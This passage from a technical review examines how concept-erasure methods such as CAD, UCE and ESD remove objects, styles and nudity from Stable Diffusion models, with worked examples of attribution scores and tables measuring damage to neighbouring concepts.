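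The comparison does separate some object weights from style weights. Chavhan and colleagues also removed weights that scored higher for the reference prompts than for the Van Gogh prompts. In the examples they show, this damaged the object but not the style. However, because the score uses absolute values, it can't distinguish weights that push the picture towards a concept from weights that push it away.

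### A linear model of what deletion does

A method called CAD, short for Component Attribution for Diffusion Model, starts from the effect of deleting weights. Nguyen and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, let J(c, w) be a number that measures how strongly a model with weights w generates concept c. They want to predict J after zeroing any chosen set of weights, and they assume that a simple sum is good enough:

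J(c, w̃) ≈ α₁m₁ + α₂m₂ + … + α_d m_d + b

Here w̃ is the edited set of weights, d is the number of weights, and b is a constant. Each mᵢ is 1 if weight i is kept and 0 if the experimenter has zeroed it. Zeroing weight i therefore lowers J by αᵢ, the weight's attribution score, regardless of which other weights are zeroed. Removing a weight with a positive score, called a positive component, should make the concept less likely to appear, while removing a negative component should have the opposite effect.

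Adding up a score for each component can predict the effect of deleting several together, even though neural networks are far from linear. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) tested this on image classifiers in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. They zeroed random sets of components, recorded how the output changed, and used linear regression to find the scores that best fitted the results. These scores predicted the effects of new random deletions well.

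Repeating this for every weight in a diffusion model would take too much computation. Shah and colleagues divided one of the classifiers, a vision transformer, into 82,944 components, each a whole row of a weight matrix. They fitted the scores using 200,000 random deletions, about 2.4 per component. At that rate, a UNet with 860 million weights would need about two billion deletions for each concept, and evaluating a diffusion model is slow because it works over many steps. With far fewer deletions than weights, many different sets of scores would fit the results equally well.

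### Replacing the experiments with a gradient

Nguyen and colleagues avoid the deletions by estimating their effects from the intact model. They use a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats a function as a straight line close to a known point. If S is the set of weights to be zeroed, then

J(c, w) − J(c, w̃) ≈ Σ (wᵢ − 0) · ∂J/∂wᵢ = Σ wᵢ · ∂J/∂wᵢ

with the sums taken over the weights in S. According to the linear model, the same difference is the sum of the αᵢ in S. Matching the two sums weight by weight gives

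αᵢ ≈ wᵢ · ∂J/∂wᵢ

The gradient measures how steeply J changes with the weight, and wᵢ is how far the weight must move to reach zero. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a neural network, gives the gradients for all the weights at once, so one forward and one backward pass can replace deleting each weight separately.

Liu and colleagues used the same product in 2023, but their loss is low when the subject appears, so removing weights with a positive product makes the subject appear, whereas J is high when the concept is strong, so removing weights with a positive score suppresses it.

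### The objective and the procedure

To erase a concept, CAD needs a J that can be calculated without judging finished pictures. In the notation used earlier for the network's noise prediction, the objective is

J(c, w) = E ‖ sg[ε̂(zₜ, c₀, t)] − ε̂(zₜ, c, t) ‖²

where c is the target concept and c₀ is a base prompt, for example an empty one. E stands for an average over images, denoising steps and random noise. With an empty base prompt, J is the average squared size of the prompt's contribution to the noise prediction, the same difference that guidance exaggerates during sampling. If J fell to zero, the name of the concept would make no difference to the prediction. Nguyen and colleagues chose this objective over the ordinary training loss because earlier work on erasure had got worse results with the training loss.

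The symbol sg means "stop gradient". The procedure treats the base prediction as fixed when it computes the gradients, even though both predictions come from the same weights. The gradient therefore reflects only how a weight affects the target prediction. If zeroing a weight would shift both predictions by the same amount, the prompt's contribution, which is the difference between them, would not change, but the weight can still get a high score. Some high-scoring weights may therefore matter to pictures in general rather than to the target concept.

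The procedure for erasing a parachute, for example, has four steps:

1. Generate a set of parachute pictures with the intact model.
2. Add noise to them, compare the network's predictions for "parachute" and for the base prompt, and compute the gradient of J.
3. Multiply each weight by its gradient to get its score.
4. Zero the weights with the highest positive scores.

Nguyen and colleagues reported in 2024 that editing Stable Diffusion 1.4 in this way took about 66 seconds per object on an RTX A5000 graphics card. ConceptPrune took 230 seconds, and ESD, which retrains the model, took 5,691. UCE took only 9 seconds for an object but 386 for an artist, because preserving other styles required extra computation. The main CAD results for objects come from the feed-forward layers alone, because the same search in other kinds of layer harmed other classes more.

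The target is the only concept that appears in J, so a weight that is vital to both parachutes and churches can get the same score as one that serves only parachutes. CAD's selection therefore addresses the first claim of the localisation hypothesis, that removing a few weights removes the concept. The experimenters have to make the edit before they can find out whether other concepts survive.

### A worked example

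A toy model with two weights shows what the scores get right and wrong. Let

J = (w₁ + 0.2w₂)², with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1

The sum in brackets is 2.2, so J is 4.84. The gradient is 2 × 2.2 = 4.4 for w₁ and 0.2 × 4.4 = 0.88 for w₂.

| Weight | Value | Gradient | Score | Actual fall in J when zeroed alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 2 | 4.4 | 8.8 | 4.80 |
| w₂ | 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

The ranking is right, and the estimate for w₂ is close. The estimate for w₁ is nearly twice the true value, and it is impossible because J starts at 4.84 and can't fall below zero. The error arises because the gradient falls from 4.4 to 0.4 as w₁ shrinks to zero. The average gradient is 2.4, and multiplying it by the starting weight of 2 gives the true value, 4.80. This is why Liu and colleagues took gradients at several points, whereas CAD takes them only at the start.

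The linear model also introduces an error, because it adds up a fixed score for each weight, while the effect of zeroing one weight depends on whether the other has been zeroed. Zeroing w₁ alone lowers J by 4.80 and zeroing w₂ alone lowers it by 0.84, which adds up to 5.64. Zeroing both lowers J by only 4.84, so no fixed pair of scores can match all three results.

The ranking can also be wrong. Suppose J = (w₁ + w₂ − 2.5)², with w₁ = 3.5 and w₂ = 1, where 2.5 stands for the fixed base prediction. Both gradients are 4, so the scores are 14 and 4. But zeroing w₁ lowers J by only 1.75, while zeroing w₂ lowers it by 3, because removing the larger weight overshoots and leaves the prediction on the other side of the target. The risk of overshooting is smaller when each weight has only a tiny effect, as most weights in a large network do, but it is greatest for the weights with the largest estimated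 effects, which are the ones CAD selects.

### How well do the scores predict real deletions?

Nguyen and colleagues tested the approximation on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 2024. They zeroed a small random set of weights, measured the actual change in J, and compared it with the predicted change, which is the sum of those weights' scores. Over 1,000 such deletions, the predicted and actual changes correlated well.

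This is good evidence that the scores carry information about J, but the effect of removing a random set of weights is easier to predict than the effect of removing the weights CAD selects. Most weights in a random set have small scores, for which a straight line is a good approximation, and errors on individual weights can cancel out in the sum. CAD removes the highest-scoring weights, and a random set will contain few of those. Correlation also ignores scale. If every prediction were twice the true value, as it nearly is for w₁ in the example, the correlation would still be perfect. That matters less for choosing which weights to remove than for predicting how large an effect removing them will have.

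The 2024 experiments by Shah and colleagues compared the approximation that CAD uses, the gradient multiplied by the parameter, with scores fitted to actual deletions. The fitted scores predicted new deletions better in all three image classifiers. This result may overstate the problem for CAD, because Shah and colleagues removed whole filters or rows, typically 5% or 10% of them at a time. A linear approximation should be more accurate when only 0.1% of the weights are removed. Still, using the gradient instead of fitted scores saves compute but loses some accuracy.

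Shah and colleagues also warn that setting a component to zero does more than remove it from the network. Later layers then receive an input unlike those they received during training. If a parachute disappears after an edit, the edit may have removed information about parachutes or disrupted the layers that use this information. Even a score that perfectly predicted the effect of every deletion would not distinguish between these two causes.

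### Few weights, but scattered by design

The published algorithm for CAD selects the k weights with the highest scores, but in the experiments Nguyen and colleagues also applied their cap on the share of weights zeroed in each row. With a cap of 0.1%, CAD would zero at most five weights in a row of 5,000, even if a concept depended on 50 of them. It would also zero weights in rows where none mattered much.

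The selection method therefore ensures that the chosen weights are few but scattered. Their spread is not evidence of where the model stores its knowledge of parachutes, and it is compatible with that knowledge being distributed over layers. Ranking all the network's weights together, with no cap, would better test whether the important ones lie close together.

A method that learns which weights to remove doesn't need such a cap. In *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models*, Yang, Cao and Xu (2024) multiplied each weight of Stable Diffusion 1.4 by an adjustable number between 0 and 1. They trained these numbers to minimise an erasure loss, such as the one used by ESD, while keeping the weights themselves fixed. After training, they set every weight whose number was 0.5 or lower to zero and returned the others to their original values.

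At the start of training, the gradient for each adjustable number is almost the same product of weight and gradient that CAD uses, but calculated for the erasure loss. Training recalculates it at every step, after the other weights have shrunk or recovered, so it can correct for some of the interactions that a single calculation misses.

For nudity, this procedure removed only 0.0012% of the weights, or about one in 80,000. A detector then found 19 exposed body parts on the usual benchmark, down from 817. CAD removed 0.075% for the same concept in the same model, a share about 60 times as large. The two searches covered different layers, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the size of the selected set depends as much on the search method as on the model. It also suggests that CAD removes more weights than it needs to.

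Yang and colleagues also compared single weights with whole neurons. They took a model that ESD had retrained to erase nudity and, in each of a series of layers, zeroed the neuron whose activation ESD had changed most. The FID on COCO captions rose from 14.32 to 17.31, whereas removing single weights from the original model gave 13.60. FID is unreliable for small differences, but a three-point rise fits what Basu and colleagues saw when they switched off up to 100 neurons. A neuron that responds to one concept often has other functions too, which are also lost when it is removed.

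The trained selection gives some evidence of where a concept's weights are, though the experimenters decided which layers it could select from. When they erased the tench, they excluded the cross-attention layers, and most of the removed weights were in the feed-forward layers and the matrices at the entrance and exit of the attention blocks. When they erased Van Gogh's style, they allowed only cross-attention layers, and most of the removed weights were in the value matrices, which determine what information the image receives from each word.

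## Does deleting those weights leave other concepts intact?

In the main test of CAD, deleting the weights left other concepts mostly, but not completely, intact. In 2024, Nguyen and colleagues applied the method to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the ten classes of ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet. For each class in turn, they zeroed 0.1% of the components, choosing those with high attribution scores for that class. They generated 500 pictures of every class and counted how many the image classifier ResNet-50 recognised.

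On average, accuracy on the target class fell from 78.2% to 1.8%, while accuracy on the other nine classes fell from 78.2% to 71.2%. The starting figures are equal because each class is the target once and one of the others nine times. The 7-point loss means ResNet-50 failed to recognise about one in eleven of the pictures it would otherwise have recognised.

| Erased class | Its accuracy before and after | Other nine classes before and after | Points lost by the other nine |
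|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | 95.8% → 4.2% | 76.2% → 73.3% | 3 |
| English springer | 93.8% → 1.4% | 76.4% → 71.9% | 5 |
| Parachute | 96.2% → 2.0% | 76.2% → 68.9% | 7 |
| Chain saw | 69.0% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 69.2% | 10 |
| Garbage truck | 85.6% → 3.8% | 77.4% → 63.7% | 14 |
| Average of all ten | 78.2% → 1.8% | 78.2% → 71.2% | 7 |

Each figure for the other nine classes is based on 4,500 pictures, which gives a sampling error of about 0.6 points. Even the 3-point loss for the golf ball is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

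Some of the spread may come from deleting the same share of weights for every class. The chain saw edit removed every chain saw, so a smaller deletion might have been enough and might have done less damage to the other classes. This doesn't explain the garbage truck result, because that edit removed less of its target than most edits did and still damaged other classes the most.

Nguyen and colleagues report only the average over the nine classes, which doesn't show how the damage was distributed. An average loss of 14 points could mean that all nine classes became somewhat worse, or that one almost disappeared while the rest barely changed. The average also understates the damage because the intact model scores so low on the cassette player that it has little accuracy to lose there.

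Nguyen and colleagues say in the main text that the deletions "do not have a significant impact on other knowledge", and they treat the result as verifying the localisation hypothesis. However, they concede in the appendix that concepts share some of the deleted weights.

### Stable Diffusion 2.1

The same method did less damage in Stable Diffusion 2.1. After correcting two errors in the published table, average accuracy on the other nine classes fell by about 2 points, from 81.0% to 78.9%. The table as printed implies a loss of only half a point, but two of its pre-edit figures must be wrong. It gives 72% and 71% for the nine classes that remain when the target is the chain saw or the English springer, whereas calculating from the individual class accuracies gives 79% in both cases. Both printed figures match UCE's results in the same rows, so they are probably copying errors.

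Erasure was also less reliable, with accuracy on the church falling only from 90.6% to 38.0%. Accuracy on the other nine classes rose slightly after that edit, so the deletion may have been too small to do much to any class. But the church doesn't explain the whole difference between the models. Without it, accuracy on the remaining nine targets in Stable Diffusion 2.1 fell to 2.4% on average, and accuracy on the other classes fell by 2.4 points, still a much smaller drop than in Stable Diffusion 1.4. It is unclear why the two models differ.

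### Deleting a larger share

Nguyen and colleagues also varied the share of weights they deleted. As the share grew, accuracy on the target fell almost to zero, and accuracy on the other classes dropped later. They infer that the model's knowledge is highly disentangled, meaning that most of the weights one concept needs are not needed by the others.

The target class declines before the others, which shows that the attribution scores are selective. If the highest-scoring weights mattered equally to every class, all the classes would decline together. However, the main experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.4 deleted enough weights to lower the other classes by 7 points, so the separation is far from perfect.

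Accuracy can also miss the start of the damage. An image counts as correct if ResNet-50 ranks "church" above its other labels, even if the stained glass is gone and the tower is crooked. Images of churches may therefore get worse well before their accuracy falls.

### Nudity

Nguyen and colleagues used the prompt "naked" to find the weights for nudity. They ran the edited models on I2P, a benchmark of about 4,700 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, and counted exposed body parts with the automatic detector NudeNet. They measured damage to other concepts with captions from COCO.

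| Model | Exposed body parts before and after | CLIP score before and after | FID before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 798 → 43 | 31.32 → 31.30 | 14.1 → 12.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 761 → 277 | 31.58 → 31.57 | 12.9 → 12.9 |
| SD-XL | 748 → 95 | 31.93 → 31.93 | not reported |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 514 → 157 | 32.08 → 30.63 | not reported |

The strongest result is from 2024, for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Deleting 0.075% of the components left fewer exposed body parts than ConceptPrune (62), ESD (88), RECE (98) or UCE (229), and kept the CLIP score closer to the intact model's than any of those four methods did.

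The results for the other models support the hypothesis less strongly. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, more than a third of the detections remained. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, where the deletion covered at most 0.03% of the parameters, nearly a third remained and the CLIP score fell by 1.45 points. None of the five methods lowered the score that much in Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the largest fall was ESD's 1.05 points, although Nguyen and colleagues call the effect minimal. Stable Diffusion 3.5 is the only diffusion transformer they tested, so it is too early to say whether CAD works as well on transformers as on UNets.

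Steady scores on COCO captions are weak evidence that the concepts closest to nudity, such as swimwear, classical sculpture and medical illustration, survived.

The low detection counts also depend on how the prompts are chosen. On two published sets of prompts designed to get around safety measures, CAD cut detections in Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 1,941 to 62 and from 414 to 5. Two stronger attacks, which use the edited model's own weights to search for a prompt, recovered nudity in 68% and 69% of attempts and parachutes in 46% and 56%. Deleting the weights stops the model from producing the concept in response to ordinary prompts, but a search can often find prompts that still produce it.

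### Methods that rewrite weights

Nguyen and colleagues ran four other erasure methods on the same ten classes. The averages below use their results for each class and the corrected starting figure for Stable Diffusion 2.1.

| Method | Target, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Other nine, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Target, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Other nine, Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 78.2% | 78.2% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
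| CAD | 1.8% | 71.2% | 6.0% | 78.9% |
| ConceptPrune | 13.3% | 66.0% | not tested | not tested |
| ESD | 0.7% | 51.2% | not tested | not tested |
| UCE | 3.3% | 78.9% | 2.5% | 73.0% |
| RECE | 0.1% | 77.8% | 0.7% | 67.9% |

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, UCE removed the target almost as thoroughly as CAD and left the other classes at their original level, without deleting any weights. UCE can take a list of concepts to preserve, and the comparison would be unfair if that list had included the other nine classes. Nguyen and colleagues mention the preservation setting only for artists' styles. In the original 2023 experiments, Gandikota and colleagues gave UCE no such list for objects and got much the same result, with 2.6% on the target and 79.8% on the other classes.

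UCE does have a general restraint. Without a list, it chooses the new matrix W that minimises

‖Wc − v\*‖² + λ‖W − W_old‖²

where c is the vector for the target's name, v\* is the output that the substitute would produce, W_old is the original matrix, and λ sets how strongly the formula resists change. For another word with vector x, the solution changes the output by

(v\* − W_old c)(c·x) / (‖c‖² + λ)

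The size of the change depends on c·x, which measures how closely the two words' vectors align. If the text encoder's vectors for "church" and "parachute" have little in common, the edit hardly affects "church".

UCE therefore spares other concepts even though it alters many weights. Li and colleagues count about 19 million of them in the cross-attention layers, or 1.8% of Stable Diffusion 1.4. If doing little damage to other concepts were enough to show that the edited weights stored the target, UCE's result would mean that the parachute concept is stored in the cross-attention layers, while CAD's would mean that it is stored in the feed-forward layers.

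The nudity results suggest why UCE does so well on objects. Every prompt in the object test names the class, so redirecting the name is enough. Many I2P prompts lead to nudity without naming it, and UCE left 229 exposed body parts across I2P, compared with 43 for CAD.

The ranking also reverses in Stable Diffusion 2.1, where scores for the other classes fell by 8 points with UCE and only 2 with CAD. How much a method harms other classes in one model is evidently a poor predictor of how much it will harm them in another.

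Five of the ten results in RECE's averages for Stable Diffusion 1.4 are actually UCE's, because Nguyen and colleagues used RECE's public models, which covered only the other five classes, including the garbage truck. UCE had left 15.6% of garbage trucks recognisable and had not harmed the other classes. RECE removed the rest, but accuracy on the other classes fell from 77.4% to 65.4%, almost as far as with CAD. Two very different methods therefore did unusual damage when they erased this class thoroughly, which suggests that the damage comes partly from the class itself and not only from the weights CAD selected.

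The results for ConceptPrune and ESD depend heavily on who ran the experiments. In 2024, Chavhan and colleagues tested ConceptPrune on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and reported 1.8% on the target and 80.4% on the other classes, far better than the 13.3% and 66.0% in the table. Nguyen and colleagues had to choose how consistently a weight must be selected over the early denoising steps before it is deleted, because the original paper didn't specify this setting. Their choice may have made ConceptPrune perform worse.

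However, some of the original figures are hard to accept. Chavhan and colleagues report 98.6% accuracy on the other nine classes after erasing the golf ball. Stable Diffusion 1.4, a close relative of the model they used, scores about 76% on those nine classes before any edit. It draws cassette players so poorly that its average would be only about 90% even if it drew the other eight classes perfectly.

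The ESD results differ because the erasure strength differed. In 2023, Gandikota and colleagues reported 12.6% accuracy on the target class and 63.2% on the other classes for the ESD-u variant, so the later run erased more of the target and did more damage to the other classes. Most methods can be adjusted to preserve more by erasing less, or the reverse. A fair comparison would plot both accuracies for every method over a range of strengths, as Nguyen and colleagues did only for CAD.

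### Neighbours are missing from the test

The ten classes are mostly unrelated to one another, so they measure general damage better than harm to neighbours.

When ConceptPrune erased the English springer, other dog breeds disappeared too. This could not lower its accuracy scores, because the only other animal in ImageNette is the tench, a fish. CAD may also have removed other dogs from Stable Diffusion 1.4 without anyone noticing. When Nguyen and colleagues tested similar artists' styles, they found that removing one could affect another.

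Losses among control concepts can also be hard to interpret. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) compares how erasing one concept affects each of the others. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, two classes, the bell cote (a small shelter for church bells) and the projector, got worse whichever concept was erased. The model generated both poorly even before any erasure. A class like this may get worse after an edit because it is fragile, even if it shares nothing in particular with the target.

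### The missing control

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, accuracy on the other classes fell by 7 points after the deletion. Some of the deleted weights may serve several concepts, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest, or deleting any 0.1% of the weights may do some harm. Deleting the same number of weights at random and measuring class accuracy again could show which explanation is right.

Neither Nguyen and colleagues nor Chavhan and colleagues report that test. Nguyen and colleagues checked their attribution scores with 1,000 random deletions but give no class accuracies for those deletions.

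The ten edits partly make up for this because they serve as controls for one another. Each deletes about the same number of weights from the same layers. A class loses nearly all its accuracy when CAD deletes the weights chosen for it, but only 7 points on average when CAD deletes those chosen for another class. Deleting that many weights therefore can't, by itself, explain why the target disappears. The 7-point loss remains unexplained, since all ten edits remove weights that matter a great deal to some class.

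In another experiment in the same paper, Nguyen and colleagues took five classes that Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew less reliably and deleted their negative components, the weights whose removal should make a concept more likely to appear. Average accuracy on the target class rose from 62% to 82%, while accuracy on the other classes fell by 2.3 points. Deleting the positive components for the same five classes had lowered accuracy on the others by 7.3 points. If the two deletions were about the same size, most of that loss came from which weights CAD removed rather than how many. But the paper gives the share of negative components only for nudity, where it was 0.1%, so this comparison can't replace a proper control.

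Deleting random weights would also be a lenient comparison, because most weights in a large network have little effect on any picture. A stricter control would delete other weights of similar size, or with a similar effect on pictures in general. If that also lowered every class's score by about 7 points, the damage would have little to do with concepts sharing weights.

The closest published experiment retrained parts of the model instead of deleting weights. Li and colleagues (2026) tested six concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each concept, they found the linear modules (whole weight matrices) that responded most to it and trained only those modules to suppress it. Afterwards, 96.8% of pictures lacked the concept. The team then repeated the training on randomly chosen modules.

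| Modules that Li and colleagues trained | Pictures without the target | CLIP score on COCO captions |
|---|---|---|
| located for the concept | 96.8% | 24.6 |
| random, same number of modules | 67.1% | 25.1 |
| random, similar number of parameters | 74.5% | 25.2 |

Editing the selected modules erased the target more completely than editing random ones, but it did not preserve other concepts better, since the CLIP score was slightly higher with random modules. The random edits also appear to have removed the target from most pictures, although these percentages include pictures in which the unedited model would have failed to draw it too. Training can evidently suppress a concept even through randomly chosen modules.

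Deleting whole modules was much less precise. When Li and colleagues set the located modules to zero, 87.5% of pictures lacked the target and the CLIP score fell to 21.5. A module contains far more than one concept's weights, so this result is weak evidence about CAD, which deletes a few weights from each row.

Switching off whole neurons has given mixed results too. In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons in the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that affect how well a picture matches a prompt. Switching off the 23 they found for Van Gogh removed the style but damaged unrelated pictures, including one of a realistic man. When they switched off the 14 they found for "dog", the model still drew dogs.

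Mansi and colleagues conclude from example pictures that the Van Gogh neurons also carry other information and that knowledge of dogs is spread across the network. The second conclusion is weaker because the number of neurons selected depends on a threshold. With a lower threshold, the method might have selected enough neurons to remove the dog.

### Erasing a concept without deleting its weights

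Even a perfect control would leave a problem with inferring that a concept is stored in the weights whose deletion erases it. In another experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.4, Nguyen and colleagues left the positive components unchanged and multiplied the negative ones by a constant.

| Change to the weights | Accuracy on the target | Accuracy on the other nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 78.2% | 78.2% |
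| positive components deleted | 1.6% | 70.4% |
| negative components multiplied by 1.5 | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| negative components multiplied by 2 | 3.5% | 70.6% |
| negative components multiplied by 3 | 0.2% | 35.8% |

Doubling the negative components worked almost as well as deleting the positive ones, and it left the other classes about as intact as CAD does. The useful range is narrow, since a factor of 1.5 did nothing and a factor of 3 ruined the other classes. The concept disappeared even though the positive components, the weights that supposedly store it, were all untouched. Nguyen and colleagues accept that the model may still hold the knowledge in this case.

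## Which other concepts are harmed when one is erased?

When CAD removes Rembrandt's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4, it can also change Caravaggio's. Both artists painted figures lit against dark backgrounds. Nguyen and colleagues reported this effect in 2024 after erasing five artists' styles one at a time. They generated pictures from 20 prompts per artist and used LPIPS to measure how much each erasure changed the pictures.

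| Erased artist | CAD: change to that artist | CAD: change to other artists | UCE: change to that artist | UCE: change to other artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picasso | 0.258 | 0.127 | 0.108 | 0.056 |
| Van Gogh | 0.198 | 0.089 | 0.202 | 0.075 |
| Rembrandt | 0.320 | 0.152 | 0.210 | 0.084 |
| Andy Warhol | 0.208 | 0.056 | 0.294 | 0.085 |
| Caravaggio | 0.243 | 0.138 | 0.178 | 0.073 |

With CAD, erasing Rembrandt or Caravaggio changed the other artists most, as we would expect if the two affect each other. But these changes are averaged over the other artists, so they don't show how much Rembrandt and Caravaggio affect each other, and erasing Picasso, who has no obvious neighbour on the list, changed the others almost as much. UCE changed the other artists less on average, but Nguyen and colleagues had set it to preserve them. ESD was much less selective. In all five cases, it changed the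 other artists more than CAD changed the erased artist.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute this, and the damage to other object classes, to components that serve many concepts. That may be right, but ESD and UCE edit different weights from CAD and also changed the other artists' styles, so styles can't overlap only in the weights that CAD selects. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026) argue in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* that much of the harm arises because erasure methods remove the visual structure a target shares with other concepts along with whatever is unique to it.

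### Measuring the damage between pairs of concepts

Few of the ten ImageNette classes are close neighbours of one another. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues address this with NetFive, a set of 25 ImageNet classes in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. Each group consists of one ImageNette class, called the anchor, and four neighbours.

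The neighbours in NetFive were found by generating 500 pictures of each anchor with the unedited model and noting which other labels were among ResNet-50's top ten predictions. For the English springer, these included the Clumber spaniel (315 pictures), English setter (160), Blenheim spaniel (45) and Border collie (39). A neighbour is therefore a class that the classifier associates with pictures of the anchor, which doesn't always match a person's idea of similarity. The church's neighbours include the library, which was in the top ten for only 17 of the 500 pictures.

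The damage that erasing concept e does to concept j is

Δ(e, j) = G₀(j) − Gₑ(j)

where G₀(j) is the share of 500 pictures of j in which ResNet-50 ranks j among its five best guesses, and Gₑ(j) is the same share after the edit. If 98% of Border collie pictures pass before the English springer is erased and 60% pass afterwards, for example, the damage is 38 points. Bui and colleagues count the top five guesses because ResNet-50 easily confuses one breed of dog with another.

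They retrained Stable Diffusion so that the target's name had the same effect as an empty prompt. When they erased the English springer, its detection rate fell to zero and those of the other four dogs dropped sharply. Most other classes hardly changed, but the bell cote and the oboe got worse whichever concept was erased, even Taylor Swift or Van Gogh. As with the fragile classes in Stable Diffusion 2.1, the unedited model drew both unreliably, with a detection rate of about 60% compared with nearly 100% for most classes.

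Bui and colleagues conclude that the damage is local because strong effects are mostly limited to concepts close to the erased one. That conclusion depends partly on their lenient measure. When they counted only the classifier's first guess, some close neighbours lost more than 60 points, and the oboe lost at least 30 whichever concept they erased. The classifier's confidence also fell slightly for unrelated concepts.

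The damage is also asymmetric, so erasing one concept may harm a second more than erasing the second harms the first. A symmetric similarity measure, such as the cosine between two text vectors, therefore can't fully predict the damage. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) examines how far the overlap between a target and its neighbours limits erasure.

### The replacement concept changes the damage

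Many erasure methods make the model generate something else when prompted with the target concept's name. Bui and colleagues erased the same concept with seven different replacements, and the choice of replacement greatly affected neighbouring concepts.

| Replacement | Example for the English springer or garbage truck | Result |
|---|---|---|
| synonym | garbage truck → waste collection vehicle | least damage, but the target largely survives |
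| close neighbour | English springer → Clumber spaniel | best preservation among the replacements that erase the target |
| broader category | English springer → dog | neighbours still get worse, and erasure is sometimes less complete |
| unrelated concept or empty prompt | English springer → "" | the target disappears, but its neighbours suffer more than with a close neighbour |

Surprisingly, replacing a springer with the broader category "dog" worked worse than replacing it with another spaniel. Bui and colleagues at first expected the broader category to do less harm than replacing the springer with nothing, because the change seems smaller. With a broader category as the replacement, they report erasure scores of 83% for the garbage truck, 91% for the French horn and 78% for the cassette player. These scores apparently measure how far detection of the target fell.

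They used these findings to design Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), which searches for a replacement automatically. With e as the target, r as the replacement, ε̂ as the original model's noise prediction and ε̂′ as the edited model's, the method uses the sum

‖ε̂′(e) − ε̂(r)‖² + λ‖ε̂′(r) − ε̂(r)‖²

Training adjusts the weights to make this sum small, while the search looks for the r that makes it large. A synonym of the target makes the first term small, so the search avoids synonyms. The second term is large for concepts that the edit disturbs, which are usually close neighbours of the target. Training then protects the chosen concept, because the same term penalises any change to it.

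Bui and colleagues tested AGE on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by erasing five ImageNette classes at once. Accuracy on the five remaining classes fell from 78.0% to 73.6%. It fell to 55.2% with the next best method, 41.2% with ESD and 23.4% with UCE. All of these methods removed at least 95% of the targets. The number of classes erased matters a lot for UCE. When Nguyen and colleagues used it in 2024 to erase one class at a time from the same model, the other classes kept their full accuracy.

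The search also depends on the list of candidate replacements. With a list written by ChatGPT, AGE preserved the remaining classes almost perfectly, but ResNet-50's top five predictions still included the target class in 58% of the images. The candidates for "church" included "chapel" and "shrine", which still look much like churches in the images.

Erasing many concepts at once also makes the damage less local. Bui and colleagues erased all 25 NetFive classes together and tested 75 others, 25 of them similar to the erased classes and 50 not. The figures below are average top-five detection rates calculated from their per-category results. The AGE figures come from a run with a hand-picked list of candidates.

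| Concepts tested | No edit | ESD | AGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 erased | 96.7% | 21.7% | 31.4% |
| 25 similar | 97.6% | 61.2% | 91.1% |
| 50 unrelated | 96.3% | 77.5% | 92.1% |

With ESD, similar concepts lost about twice as much as unrelated ones, but the unrelated ones still lost 19 points. Losses also varied widely among the similar concepts. The animals closest to the erased dogs, including the Chihuahua and the red fox, fell only from 100% to 94.4%, while electronic devices such as laptops and televisions fell from 92.0% to 21.6%. AGE preserved far more than ESD but also left more of the targets in place, so not all of its advantage comes from choosing better replacements.

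The most harmful combination of targets varies by method. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) reports tests on FLUX.1-dev in which each method erased three objects at a time. With ESD, accuracy on the other classes was 47% after erasing the parachute, banana and Siamese cat, but 84% after erasing the cassette player, chain saw and French horn. With the paper's own method, accuracy was higher after erasing the parachute group (78%) than after erasing the cassette player group (61%).

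### Different kinds of neighbour

ResNet-50's guesses identify neighbours that look alike to a classifier. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, introduced a benchmark called EraseBench that covers four kinds of relation:

- objects that look alike, such as the cat and the tiger
- artists with similar styles, such as Van Gogh and Cézanne
- members of the same category, such as the goldfish and the guppy
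- things that people commonly pair, such as the lock and the key

They call the third kind "subset-superset", although most of its examples are two members of one category rather than a category and its member.

They tested five methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4: ESD, UCE, Receler, MACE and AdvUnlearn. Receler inserts small trained layers after cross-attention. MACE combines a closed-form edit with small trained add-on matrices. AdvUnlearn trains the model against prompts designed to bring the target back. They used CLIP to check whether each picture showed the requested concept.

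| Method | Erased object | Similar objects | Similar artists | Paired concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 86.5% | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% |

Four of the five methods lowered scores for similar objects by about 20 points and for paired concepts by 18 to 31 points. Artist concepts were harmed most with ESD, AdvUnlearn and Receler. Scores for members of the same category also fell, from 92.1% to 66.9% with MACE and to 36.7% with Receler.

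UCE did the least harm to other concepts, but for objects this is partly because it left much of the target in place. The comparison is fairer for artists, where UCE and MACE removed the target about equally well (21.1% and 20.2% remained). UCE still preserved similar artists better than MACE did, by 12 points.

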